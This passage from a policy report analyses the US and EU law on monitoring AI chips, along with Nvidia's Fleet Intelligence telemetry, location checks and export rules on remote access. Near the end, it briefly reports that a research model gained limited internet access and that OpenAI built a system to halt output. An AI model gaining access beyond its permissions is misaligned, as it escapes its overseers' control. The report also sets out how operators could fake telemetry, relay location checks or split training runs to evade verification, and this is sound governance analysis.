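A regulator needs legal authority to collect even a customer's name and monthly total of computation. No court appears to have ruled on monitoring AI chips, so anyone asking what US law allows has to reason from cases about phones, hotels, electricity meters and fishing boats.

### Records held by a cloud company

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. If collecting chip readings is a search, the government usually needs a warrant, which a judge issues on probable cause, though there are exceptions. The amendment doesn't limit the collection if it isn't a search.

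For decades, the Fourth Amendment probably would not have protected a tenant's readings, because the cloud company holds them. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied this to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), however, it refused to apply the doctrine to seven days of phone-location records. It went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), holding that police had conducted a search when they obtained two hours of location data from Google.

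The justices treated location records differently because they reveal far more about a person than cheques or phone numbers do, and because people don't really choose to share them, since modern life is hard without a phone. Neither reason fits chip rental well. A company that rents 10,000 chips negotiates a contract and knows that the provider meters its use, and the readings don't show where people go. A court would therefore probably treat rental and billing records like bank records. It is harder to predict how a court would treat more detailed readings. The *Chatrie* majority compared location histories to emails and documents, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A developer could make the same argument about readings that reveal its model's structure.

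Collecting less data might not avoid the problem. The government argued in *Chatrie* that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, and the majority answered that protection doesn't depend on the quality or quantity of the information. A device that reports only violations is easier to defend. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop isn't a search, since it reveals only contraband, which nobody has a right to possess. But training a model is usually legal, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of permitted work also reveals lawful activity.

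The closest ruling on power readings is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), from the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. A city-owned utility in Illinois recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes and kept the data for up to three years. The judges held that this was a search, because the readings could show when people slept and which appliances they owned. They relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision that learning something by inference can still be a search. The ruling weakens the argument that chip telemetry is harmless because it contains no code or data.

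Naperville won anyway, because the Seventh Circuit found the search reasonable. Utility staff collected the data to run the grid, nobody entered a home, and the police needed a warrant or court order to see the readings. The court warned that shorter intervals or easier police access could change the result. Detecting training from a building's meter takes about two readings a second, 1,800 times as many as Naperville collected. But a data centre is a commercial building, and the Fourth Amendment protects homes most strongly.

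### Inspecting a business

The cloud company also has rights in its own records. A Los Angeles rule required hotels to keep a guest register for 90 days and show it to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty.

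A government can meet the requirement for advance review fairly easily. An official can issue an administrative subpoena, which is often a simple form and doesn't require probable cause, and a business that objects can ask a judge to cancel it. The Supreme Court's ruling also left intact hotels' duty to keep a register. By analogy, Congress could require operators to record and store chip readings, and let an agency demand them by subpoena. Los Angeles had objected that advance review would give hotels time to falsify their registers, but the Court replied that police could guard the register or obtain a warrant without notice. A hash of the stored chip readings, sent to the agency beforehand, would also protect against falsification.

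A live feed is harder to fit into this scheme because a company can't contest each reading before it leaves the site. A single review before the feed starts might be enough, though this is an inference.

Closely regulated industries are an exception. Inspectors may search them without a warrant or advance review if the government has a substantial interest, the inspections are necessary, and the rules limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognised only four such industries in 45 years: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. AI computing has no comparable history of regulation, so it would be a weak candidate for the exception today.

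Two appeals courts have considered whether a regulator can track a business continuously. One of them, the Fifth Circuit, threw out a federal rule that made charter boats report their GPS position at least once an hour, all year, in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023). The court decided the case on administrative-law grounds but added that the rule "very likely violated the Fourth Amendment".

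The administrative grounds could matter just as much for AI. The fisheries statute let the agency require equipment that helps with enforcement, but the Fifth Circuit found that knowing a boat's location didn't help enforce any of the statute's provisions. Captains already had to report their trips, and the government's lawyer couldn't name one inaccurate report. The tracker cost $3,000, plus monthly fees, for businesses that earned about $26,000 a year. An agency that already received reports of training runs would face the same objection if it also demanded readings. It would have a stronger case if Congress had expressly authorised the readings, or if it could show that companies had misreported their runs.

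The First Circuit reached the opposite result in November 2025, when it upheld a Maine rule requiring trackers on lobster boats. According to Bloomberg Government's *Maine's Lobster Boat Tracking Regulation Upheld by Appeals Panel* (2025), the judges treated lobster fishing as a closely regulated industry. Courthouse News Service reports that the trackers transmit a boat's position every minute at sea and that owners can't turn them off.

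One of the lobstermen, Frank Thompson, has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The *Thompson Reply* (2026), filed in July, argues that appeals courts are split over whether the Fourth Amendment's protection against physical trespass limits inspections of this kind. Maine's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) says that Thompson never raised the trespass argument in the First Circuit. A ruling on that argument would affect the choice of sensor for AI chips. If the government clamps an electrical current probe to a company's cable, it places a device on private property, much like a tracker on a boat, whereas reading the chip's existing counters requires no new hardware.

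### What a cloud company may volunteer

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids a cloud company that notices a suspicious training run from voluntarily reporting it to the government. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records*, a company that offers computing services to the public may not knowingly give a government body records about a customer. The Act defines these services as computer storage or processing, which seems to include renting out AI chips. Chip telemetry tied to a customer's account probably counts as "records", although no court has considered the question.

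The exceptions are narrow. The company may disclose records if the customer consents, or if disclosure is necessary to provide the service or protect the company's own rights or property. It may also disclose them if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. A provider could therefore report a customer it believed was about to help someone release a pathogen, but not merely because a customer's run seemed likely to exceed 10^26 FLOP.

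The ban applies only to disclosure to government bodies, so a company may give the same records to a private auditor. If the auditor were collecting them for the government, a court would probably still apply the ban. A developer that trains on its own chips has no customer to protect, so the Act wouldn't prevent it from reporting its own run.

The Act also limits what the government can compel a provider to disclose. A subpoena yields only basic details, such as the customer's name, address, means of payment, type of service and session times. For other records, the government needs the customer's consent, a warrant, or a court order based on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation. The simple subpoena that would satisfy *Patel* would therefore not cover most of a cloud customer's telemetry. The Act also does not clearly allow an order for continuing disclosure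 of future readings, because it was written for records that a provider already holds.

These limits are a serious obstacle to Heim and colleagues' proposal that providers report suspected violations to a regulator. Such reporting would need either a new exception from Congress or the customers' consent. Consent is quicker to obtain, since a provider could require it from customers who rent the few configurations large enough to train a frontier model.

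### US reporting duties

Executive Order 14110 avoided this problem by placing its 10^26 FLOP reporting duty on developers. President Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The president can also demand information, require reports and inspect premises to administer the law. Developers had to report their current and planned training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

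In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making AI companies' reports quarterly and extending them to work planned for the next six months. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the proposal on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. No court had decided whether the Defense Production Act could support routine reporting by AI companies. A future president who used the same law to require real-time monitoring would face that question too, and the requirement would be harder to defend.

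The order also covered foreign customers of US cloud companies. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed that cloud companies verify these customers' identities. The companies would also have had to report, normally within 15 days, foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues point out that the proposal did not cover domestic customers and suggest extending it to them.

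The legal basis for the customer checks was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency. A January 2021 order about foreign hackers renting US servers had already called for identity checks. BIS took comments on its proposal until the end of April 2024 but had issued no final rule by January 2025, and none appears to have followed. The rescission ended the instruction to report AI training but left the 2021 order in place, so the identity checks still had a legal basis. The reporting requirement might also have conflicted with the Stored Communications Act, which has no explicit exception for duties created by an agency's rule.

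No known US federal or state AI law requires live monitoring of training, leaving aside export controls, including the rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. A narrower duty could exist in some state's energy or procurement rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to Executive Order 14110 because it also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, so regulators in both states depend on what developers disclose.

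### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold than the US order did. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that could pose systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 2.9 days, so a developer that waited until then could notify the Commission on day 17 of a 29-day run. According to the Act's preamble, developers should give notice earlier, because they allocate computing in advance and can tell before training ends that a model will exceed the threshold.

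The duty applies to developers that put models on the EU market, wherever they train them. It doesn't require data centres to monitor their chips. Developers must also document how much computation the training used, how long it took, and its known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission can request documents, evaluate models, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. The Commission might be able to use them to obtain stored power or usage logs, but the Act doesn't expressly provide for a live feed.

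Officials who receive this information must protect trade secrets, including source code, and may request only data that is strictly necessary. The trade secret rule governs how officials handle information, so it doesn't give developers a general right to refuse requests. The necessity rule could still restrict the choice of sensor, because an official would struggle to justify collecting 10 million electrical current readings a second when a few hundred might be enough.

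EU data-protection law applies only to information about identifiable living people, so it usually doesn't cover readings about a company's computing. Whether data counts as personal depends on who holds it and what else they know. In Breyer v Germany (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a website visitor's changing IP address can be personal data if the site's operator has reasonable means of identifying the visitor. In EDPS v SRB (2025), it held that the same coded data can be personal for one holder and not for another.

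The total power of a large building is almost never personal data. A chip reading labelled with a job number is personal data for an operator that can match the number to a named researcher, but perhaps not for a verifier that can't. Power readings that reveal a chatbot user's age, as in the experiment by Fu and colleagues, would be personal data if someone could link them to that user. Whoever collects personal data needs a legal basis, must collect no more than necessary, and must follow further rules before sending it outside the EU.

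### Monitoring across borders

International law generally bars a government from enforcing its laws on another country's territory without that country's consent. The usual authority is the 1927 Lotus judgment, by the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. A government can still order companies within its reach to hand over data they keep abroad. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, requires cloud companies to produce records they control, wherever they store them. In findings printed in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, Congress acknowledged that foreign law may forbid disclosures that US law requires, and pointed to international agreements as a way to resolve the conflict.

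China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU where this would conflict with EU or member-state law. Most chip telemetry is non-personal, so the Data Act may restrict its transfer more often than data-protection law does.

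Contracts can supply some of the missing consent. A chip seller can make monitoring a condition of sale, and a data centre can write it into its customers' contracts. However, a contract binds only those who sign it, and it can't authorise monitoring the host country forbids.

A host country may also object to the hardware itself. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited calls by US lawmakers for location tracking. The agency published no technical evidence with its notice. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors that would allow remote access or control.

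The dispute continued after Nvidia developed software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. According to TRT World, the software would be optional and would also use telemetry to monitor the health and inventory of a data centre's chips. The Chinese regulator questioned whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems, and Nvidia again denied that they could.

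China has a reason to object even if no backdoor exists, because a US court may be able to order a company subject to US law to hand over any readings it receives. An operator could address this by keeping the readings on a server in its own country, but a US verifier would then need that country's cooperation to see them.

### A foreign data centre with several customers

Suppose a US agency wants readings every second from the chips in a Dutch data centre. A Dutch company owns the data centre and rents chips to a US AI developer, a German bank and a Dutch university. The agency would need permission from several parties.

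| Who must agree | Why | Without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress, if the agency wants to compel disclosure | No known AI law gives the agency power to demand live readings | The agency can only ask, or use a power such as export licensing |
| The Dutch government | Official inspections and sensors on Dutch territory need its consent | The agency can't enforce its demand there |
| The data centre company | It controls the counters and the building | The agency needs a court with power over the company |
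| Each customer | Its contract may make usage data confidential | The company may have to break the contract or leave that customer's chips out |

Even if they all agree, EU law may restrict the transfer. If the university's job records identify individual researchers, the data centre needs a legal basis under EU data-protection law, and a duty created only by US law doesn't count as one. Removing names and job numbers before sending the readings would help, if the agency couldn't still identify the researchers.

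If a US cloud company runs the data centre, however, the agency can use US courts, and the CLOUD Act lets those courts order the company to produce records stored in the Netherlands. But the Stored Communications Act probably prevents the company from handing over the readings voluntarily, so the agency would need the customers' consent, a warrant or a court order. An order for stored records might not cover future readings, and EU law could still forbid the transfer.

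The customers' constitutional rights would also differ. In United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect property in Mexico belonging to a foreigner with no significant voluntary connection to the United States. The German bank and the Dutch university would probably have no protection under that rule, but the US developer could still argue that the search was unreasonable.

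If the bank refuses, the data centre could exclude the chips the bank rents from monitoring. This is possible with readings from individual chips but not with a single building meter, which also records the bank's share of the power. The excluded chips would be an obvious place to hide a training run, and the agency would have to rely on someone else to check them.

An agreement between the two governments would probably be most workable, with a Dutch regulator collecting the readings and telling the US agency only whether the work matches what the data centre declared. The bank might accept supervision by a European regulator more readily, and the raw readings would stay in the Netherlands. But the regulator would need legal power to compel live readings, which the AI Act doesn't clearly provide.

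## Monitoring systems already in use

Nvidia already collects readings from more than 100,000 data centre chips that its customers run, through a service called Fleet Intelligence. Customers take part under commercial terms, and no law compels them to. They install a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads the chips' counters and sends the results to a cloud service that Nvidia hosts, where the customer sees them on a dashboard. Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence to help data centres find faults and wasted capacity, and has since made it part of its response to chip smuggling.

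### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that can read data from chips but can't change how they work. The company also said its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors, after Chinese officials had raised concerns about such features that summer. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs wrote that the service was unlikely to do much to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

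Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available on 11 May 2026, free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data centre chips (Nvidia, 2026, *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*). It also published the agent's source code so that customers could check what it collects.

In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol before becoming official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cites Bloomberg. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. It was unclear whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

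On 30 November, eleven days after the US rule on remote access took effect, Nvidia announced a broader requirement that all neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States use Fleet Intelligence. The stated purpose, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, is to let customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits".

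TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for operators that refuse, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company gave no start date. The obvious sanction is to stop selling to the operator. That would hurt an operator that is still expanding, but not one that already has the chips it needs or buys them second-hand. Chips already delivered would keep running because the software can't switch them off, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that this would be true even if Nvidia found its chips in China.

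The requirement doesn't cover US operators such as Meta, so Fleet Intelligence could miss many of the largest training runs even if every foreign neocloud complied.

### What Nvidia receives

The readings pass from NVML through Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), Nvidia's tool for managing large numbers of chips, to the agent. The agent can send them to Nvidia, save them to a file or pass them to the operator's own monitoring software. Nvidia's *Architecture* page labels sending them to Nvidia as optional, so an operator could install the agent and send Nvidia nothing. A requirement to "use" the service therefore has to involve more than installing the agent.

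Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects and why. Some entries are facts about the machine, such as its name, internet address and the time it last started. Others are readings that the agent takes repeatedly. The last column of this table adds what a verifier might learn from each entry.

| What the agent collects | Why an operator wants it | What a verifier might learn |
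|---|---|---|
| Chip serial number | Warranty claims and inventory | Which chip is reporting |
| Public internet address | Tracing outside access | Roughly where the server connects to the internet |
| Power draw and total energy | Billing and power budgets | A rough upper limit on computation |
| Memory in use | Warning that a job may run out of memory | The approximate size of a model |
| Activity of the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices | Tuning software | Whether the chip is doing the kind of arithmetic AI uses |
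| Traffic on the links between chips | Finding bottlenecks in large jobs | Which chips may be working together |

The list includes all nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses, as well as traffic on the fast links between chips, which their classifier lacked. But the list does not include what job a chip is running, or whether the job is training. Nvidia would have to infer this from the readings, and its documentation describes no classifier for doing so.

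The readings may also be too infrequent for such a classifier. The operator sets how often the agent collects them, and an example configuration from Nvidia collects them every two minutes. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier looks for patterns within half a minute, and at that rate most half-minutes would contain no reading. The same example appears to turn off a group of detailed measurements that includes tensor core activity and two of the nine counters.

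Slow readings could still reveal a very large run. Over 29 days, each chip would produce about 20,900 sets of readings. If 100,000 chips stayed busy for a month, exchanged data heavily and all paused whenever one of them failed, an analyst would have good reason to suspect pre-training. Smaller runs, disguised runs and reinforcement learning would be much harder to recognise. None of the experiments with chip counters sampled this slowly, so the error rates at this sampling rate are unknown.

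BIS would see less than Nvidia does. Under the announced arrangement, customers use the service to show BIS which chips they have and where they are. Nvidia did not mention a live feed to the agency in its announcement. An audit might rely on the inventory report, which operators can download as a spreadsheet, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*. Since anyone can edit a spreadsheet, an auditor would do better to view the records on Nvidia's servers. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the operator can change this.

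### What attestation adds

For its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, Nvidia can also check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. Nvidia describes the process roughly as follows:

1. The agent asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a key that Nvidia can trace back to its own certificates.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
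4. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

The check runs once a day, or whenever the customer asks. Fleet Intelligence doesn't offer it for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, even though the H100 supports attestation.

A pass is good evidence that a particular chip exists and was running approved firmware that day, but little evidence that the telemetry is accurate. Nvidia says the chip signs the firmware measurements, but doesn't mention it signing readings such as power draw or utilisation. Those readings pass through software on a server that the operator controls, and the operator also configures where the agent looks for DCGM. A dishonest operator could probably point the agent at a program that produces false readings, or modify the agent, since its code is public. Fleet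 Intelligence is therefore better suited to counting chips than to finding out what an uncooperative operator does with them.

### Estimating location from signal delay

A genuine chip can still be in the wrong country. Nvidia estimates a chip's location from the delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that these estimates are about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address. Such a lookup usually gives the right country but often not the right city.

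The method relies on a physical limit. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a quick reply can't have come from far away. Suppose a chip should be in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, and Nvidia measures the delay from a server about 300 kilometres away in Singapore. The shortest possible round trip is:

2 × 300 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 3 milliseconds

Cables don't run in straight lines and network equipment adds some delay, so the reply might take 5 milliseconds. A signal can cover 1,000 kilometres in that time, there and back, which means the chip is at most 500 kilometres from Singapore. If someone had moved it to Shenzhen in southern China, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least:

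2 × 2,600 km ÷ 200 km per millisecond = 26 milliseconds

The 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen. A 30-millisecond reply would not show that the chip was there, because a congested network could delay a reply from Kuala Lumpur by just as much. Nvidia could repeat the measurement from servers in other cities. Each reply sets a maximum distance from one server, and the chip must be within all of those distances. But delay can only rule places out, so a slow reply is a reason to ask questions but does not prove smuggling.

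An operator can't make a signal travel faster, but it could leave a computer near Kuala Lumpur to answer for a chip in Shenzhen. To prevent this, Nvidia could send a new random number for each check and require the chip to sign it. Signing would have to take very little time or a very predictable amount of time, because every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. It is unclear whether Nvidia does this. TecnoAndroid notes that the company hasn't specified how it will verify locations during audits.

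It is also unclear whether, or how much, the released product relies on signal delay. Nvidia's list of collected data includes the server's public internet address but no measurement of delay, although Nvidia could measure delay at its own end. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, but operators assign the zones themselves. An operator that moved its chips could leave the old zone label in place and disguise the internet address by routing traffic through another country. For an audit, a delay measurement would be far more useful than the zone label or the internet address.

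None of this works on a chip that is switched off, because it sends no reply and there is no delay to measure. The same is true if the operator removes the agent or disconnects the server from the internet, or if a firewall blocks the connection, as Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* page warns can happen. Nvidia would then have only the last location from which the chip replied, and could not tell a server waiting for repairs from one being shipped to China. If 1% of 100,000 chips were offline for ordinary reasons on a given day, 1,000 chips would send no reply. Somebody would have to visit the site to find out why a chip was offline, and Nvidia says that it will continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

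Customers have enrolled more than 100,000 chips by installing the agent, about as many as in the single cluster used as an example throughout this report. That figure doesn't measure how accurately Nvidia locates the chips, how quickly it would notice if one moved, or how easily an operator could fool it. To test the system, Nvidia or an independent tester would have to move some chips without warning, try to disguise the move, and count how many the system caught and how many unmoved chips it wrongly flagged. The enrolled chips are also a favourable sample, because a smuggler has no reason to enrol.

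### What operators already measure

Data centre operators collected most of these readings long before Fleet Intelligence existed. DCGM supplies them on the operator's own machines, but Jacobs notes that it has no central display and usually takes some work to connect to other systems.

Operators use much of this data for maintenance. Chips automatically correct small memory errors and count them, and operators use rising counts to decide which chips to replace first. Errors on the links between chips can indicate a badly seated cable. If a chip slows itself down, separate counters show whether the cause was heat or a limit on its power supply, so staff know whether to check the cooling or the electrics.

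The same readings help with billing and planning. Nvidia recommends one of its power readings for billing, and the energy counter for working out which tenants use the most electricity. Operators also check that each chip stays within its power limit, since a building has limited power to share among them. They use records of how busy the chips are to decide when to move jobs or buy more hardware.

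Nvidia publishes telemetry and fleet management standards for its cloud partners and requires them to deliver metrics and logs within 120 seconds. A two-minute delay hardly matters for a training run that lasts weeks. A regulator that wanted near-real-time readings from these companies could build on systems they already need, and would mostly have to decide who receives the data and whether to trust it.

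Operators often know what kind of work is running from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. Nvidia's Base Command, for example, schedules AI jobs and organises their datasets. A company that trains its own models has detailed scheduler records, but a cloud company that rents out whole machines may know only who rented them and for how long. Fleet Intelligence works with any scheduler, but its listed data doesn't include the scheduler's job descriptions. A verifier that obtained both the Fleet Intelligence data and the job descriptions could look for contradictions, such as a job listed as inference that runs on thousands of chips constantly exchanging data.

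Routine telemetry is also useful to a verifier because an operator needs accurate readings to run its business. Its own copy is therefore probably accurate, even if the copy it sends to a regulator isn't. To hide a large run convincingly, the operator might also have to falsify its electricity records, repair history and customer bills, and keep them all consistent. This is harder than changing one stream of numbers, but a determined company that controls all these records could still do it.

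### How developers monitor their own runs

A developer can see directly what an outside verifier has to infer about a training run. It has the code and training data, can track the model's prediction errors as they fall, and can read the model's outputs during reinforcement learning. It can also stop the run, which Nvidia can't do through Fleet Intelligence.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access.

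The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide what to do. In that time, the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would perform only about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly 0.001% of a 10^26 FLOP threshold. But a model that writes 50 tokens a second could produce another 1,750 tokens, enough to send several commands to other computers. Stopping a model's output mainly protects against what the model does while it is running, because it doesn't delete the weights and the developer can resume the run later.

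An outside verifier might be able to confirm a halt. If the chips were only generating text, their power draw should fall when the output stops, and a meter that records once a second would show the drop well within the 35 seconds. Fleet Intelligence, which takes one reading every two minutes, could miss a short halt. Filler arithmetic like Meta's could keep power draw up after the real work had stopped, so the verifier would need to know whether the site uses it.

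## How monitoring fits export-control enforcement

To enforce US export controls, BIS mostly needs to know where AI chips are, who uses them and how many each customer can access. It less often needs to know whether the chips are training a model. This is clearest in its newest rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect on 19 November 2026.

### The rule on remote access

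Chinese companies already needed a licence to buy the most advanced US-designed AI chips, but it was less clear whether they could rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres opened in Southeast Asia to meet the demand for rentals. According to BIS (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get round the existing restrictions.

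An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. TPP (total processing performance) is the measure of chip capacity in US export rules. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

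A chip exporter has to obtain details of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls any of the centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before going ahead.

The 12 million TPP may be at one data centre or spread across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked, including through digital links, to share resources and workloads as a unified whole. Indirect access also counts. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company.

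The rule continues to apply after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Japan installs 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese banks, and a year later the subsidiary of a Chinese company asks to rent 800 of them, which total about 12.7 million TPP. The operator would need BIS's permission first, even though the chips would not move. Data centres that already provided this much computing to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue.

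BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who rents them. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date.

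The legal basis for the data centre control is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that export rules don't cover the service of providing computing power, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. BIS also supported a bill to extend its powers to cloud services, but Congress hasn't passed it. An operator could cite both facts in a challenge to the rule.

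### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

This is 95 servers with eight chips each, worth about $23 million assuming Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 per chip. Five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would also exceed the threshold, by National Law Review's calculation.

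At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second. To reach the best-known compute threshold, they would need:

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 333 million seconds, or about 10.6 years

Even with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, the run would take more than five years. Newer chips don't shorten it, because the rule limits total computing capacity and so allows fewer of them. The limit is therefore far below the capacity a frontier-scale run needs.

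The 758 chips could still fine-tune a large model with 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, or match the computation used to train Llama 3 70B in about eight months. They could also run a finished model for many users. But a monitor designed to detect runs of 10^26 FLOP would not help enforce the rule. Even an alarm triggered by activity on 1,000 or more chips, as in the earlier example, would miss a customer over the threshold.

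The measure counts chips, not hours, so renting 800 H100s for a day appears to be treated the same as renting them for a year. BIS also seems to add together the chips that all covered companies can access at a site. If so, two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together put the data centre over the limit.

### Matching the rule to evidence

| What BIS has to establish | Kind of fact | Possible evidence |
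|---|---|---|
| The chips are in a data centre outside the United States | Location | Shipping records, site visits, location checks |
| A customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country | Ownership | Company registers, the data centre's customer checks |
| Another customer is acting for such a company | Ownership and control | Contracts, payments, records of who receives a model |
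| Covered companies have access to more than 12 million TPP | Capacity | Rental records, chip inventories |
| Several data centres work as one | Capacity | Network records, shared scheduling software |
| The customers have changed since delivery | Ownership and capacity | Updated customer lists |
| The chips run only an exempt recommender system | Type of work | The report to BIS, code inspection, workload classification |

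The rule depends mostly on location and ownership, and capacity can usually be determined by counting chips. Workload classification is relevant only to the last row. If two companies train the same model with the same software and chips, their power draw will look the same even if one has a parent company in Shanghai and the other has one in Chicago. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can help establish which chips are at a site, but the data it collects doesn't identify the customer's owners.

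Most of these facts don't require real-time readings. A monthly customer list would show a new Chinese tenant within a few weeks, before 758 H100s could complete 1% of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Monthly lists would be less useful for catching short rentals, since a customer could finish a small fine-tuning job and leave between two lists, but rental records kept for a year would still show the rental.

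Usage readings could matter more for an older control. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for" a company from a listed country. BIS now reads this to include chips for a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with "greater than 50 percent of total compute", and maintains that this was always the meaning. Suppose a Chinese customer rents 40% of a site's chips and keeps them 60% busy, while everyone else's chips are 20% busy. The customer's share of the computation is:

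(0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 67%

This customer is below the limit when measured by chips rented but well above it when measured by work done. Utilisation counters could measure the work done, but BIS's wording doesn't make clear which measure applies.

Network readings could help show whether data centres are linked. A company might rent 700 H100s at each of ten sites, keeping each site under 12 million TPP. If dividing the work didn't reduce efficiency, the 7,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 14 months. Traffic between the sites might reveal that the chips were training one model. However, the definition is unclear about whether sites count as linked when only the customer connects them.

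Monitoring would not help with computing rented inside the United States, because the new rule doesn't cover chips that have never been exported. The customer checks that BIS proposed for US cloud companies in January 2024 would have addressed part of this gap.

### Checking the recommender exemption

A commercial recommender system ranks, filters or suggests products or content, such as the next video in an app. A data centre can provide covered companies with computing for these systems without the new licence if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. WilmerHale notes that the exemption excludes any system designed or used to generate new content.

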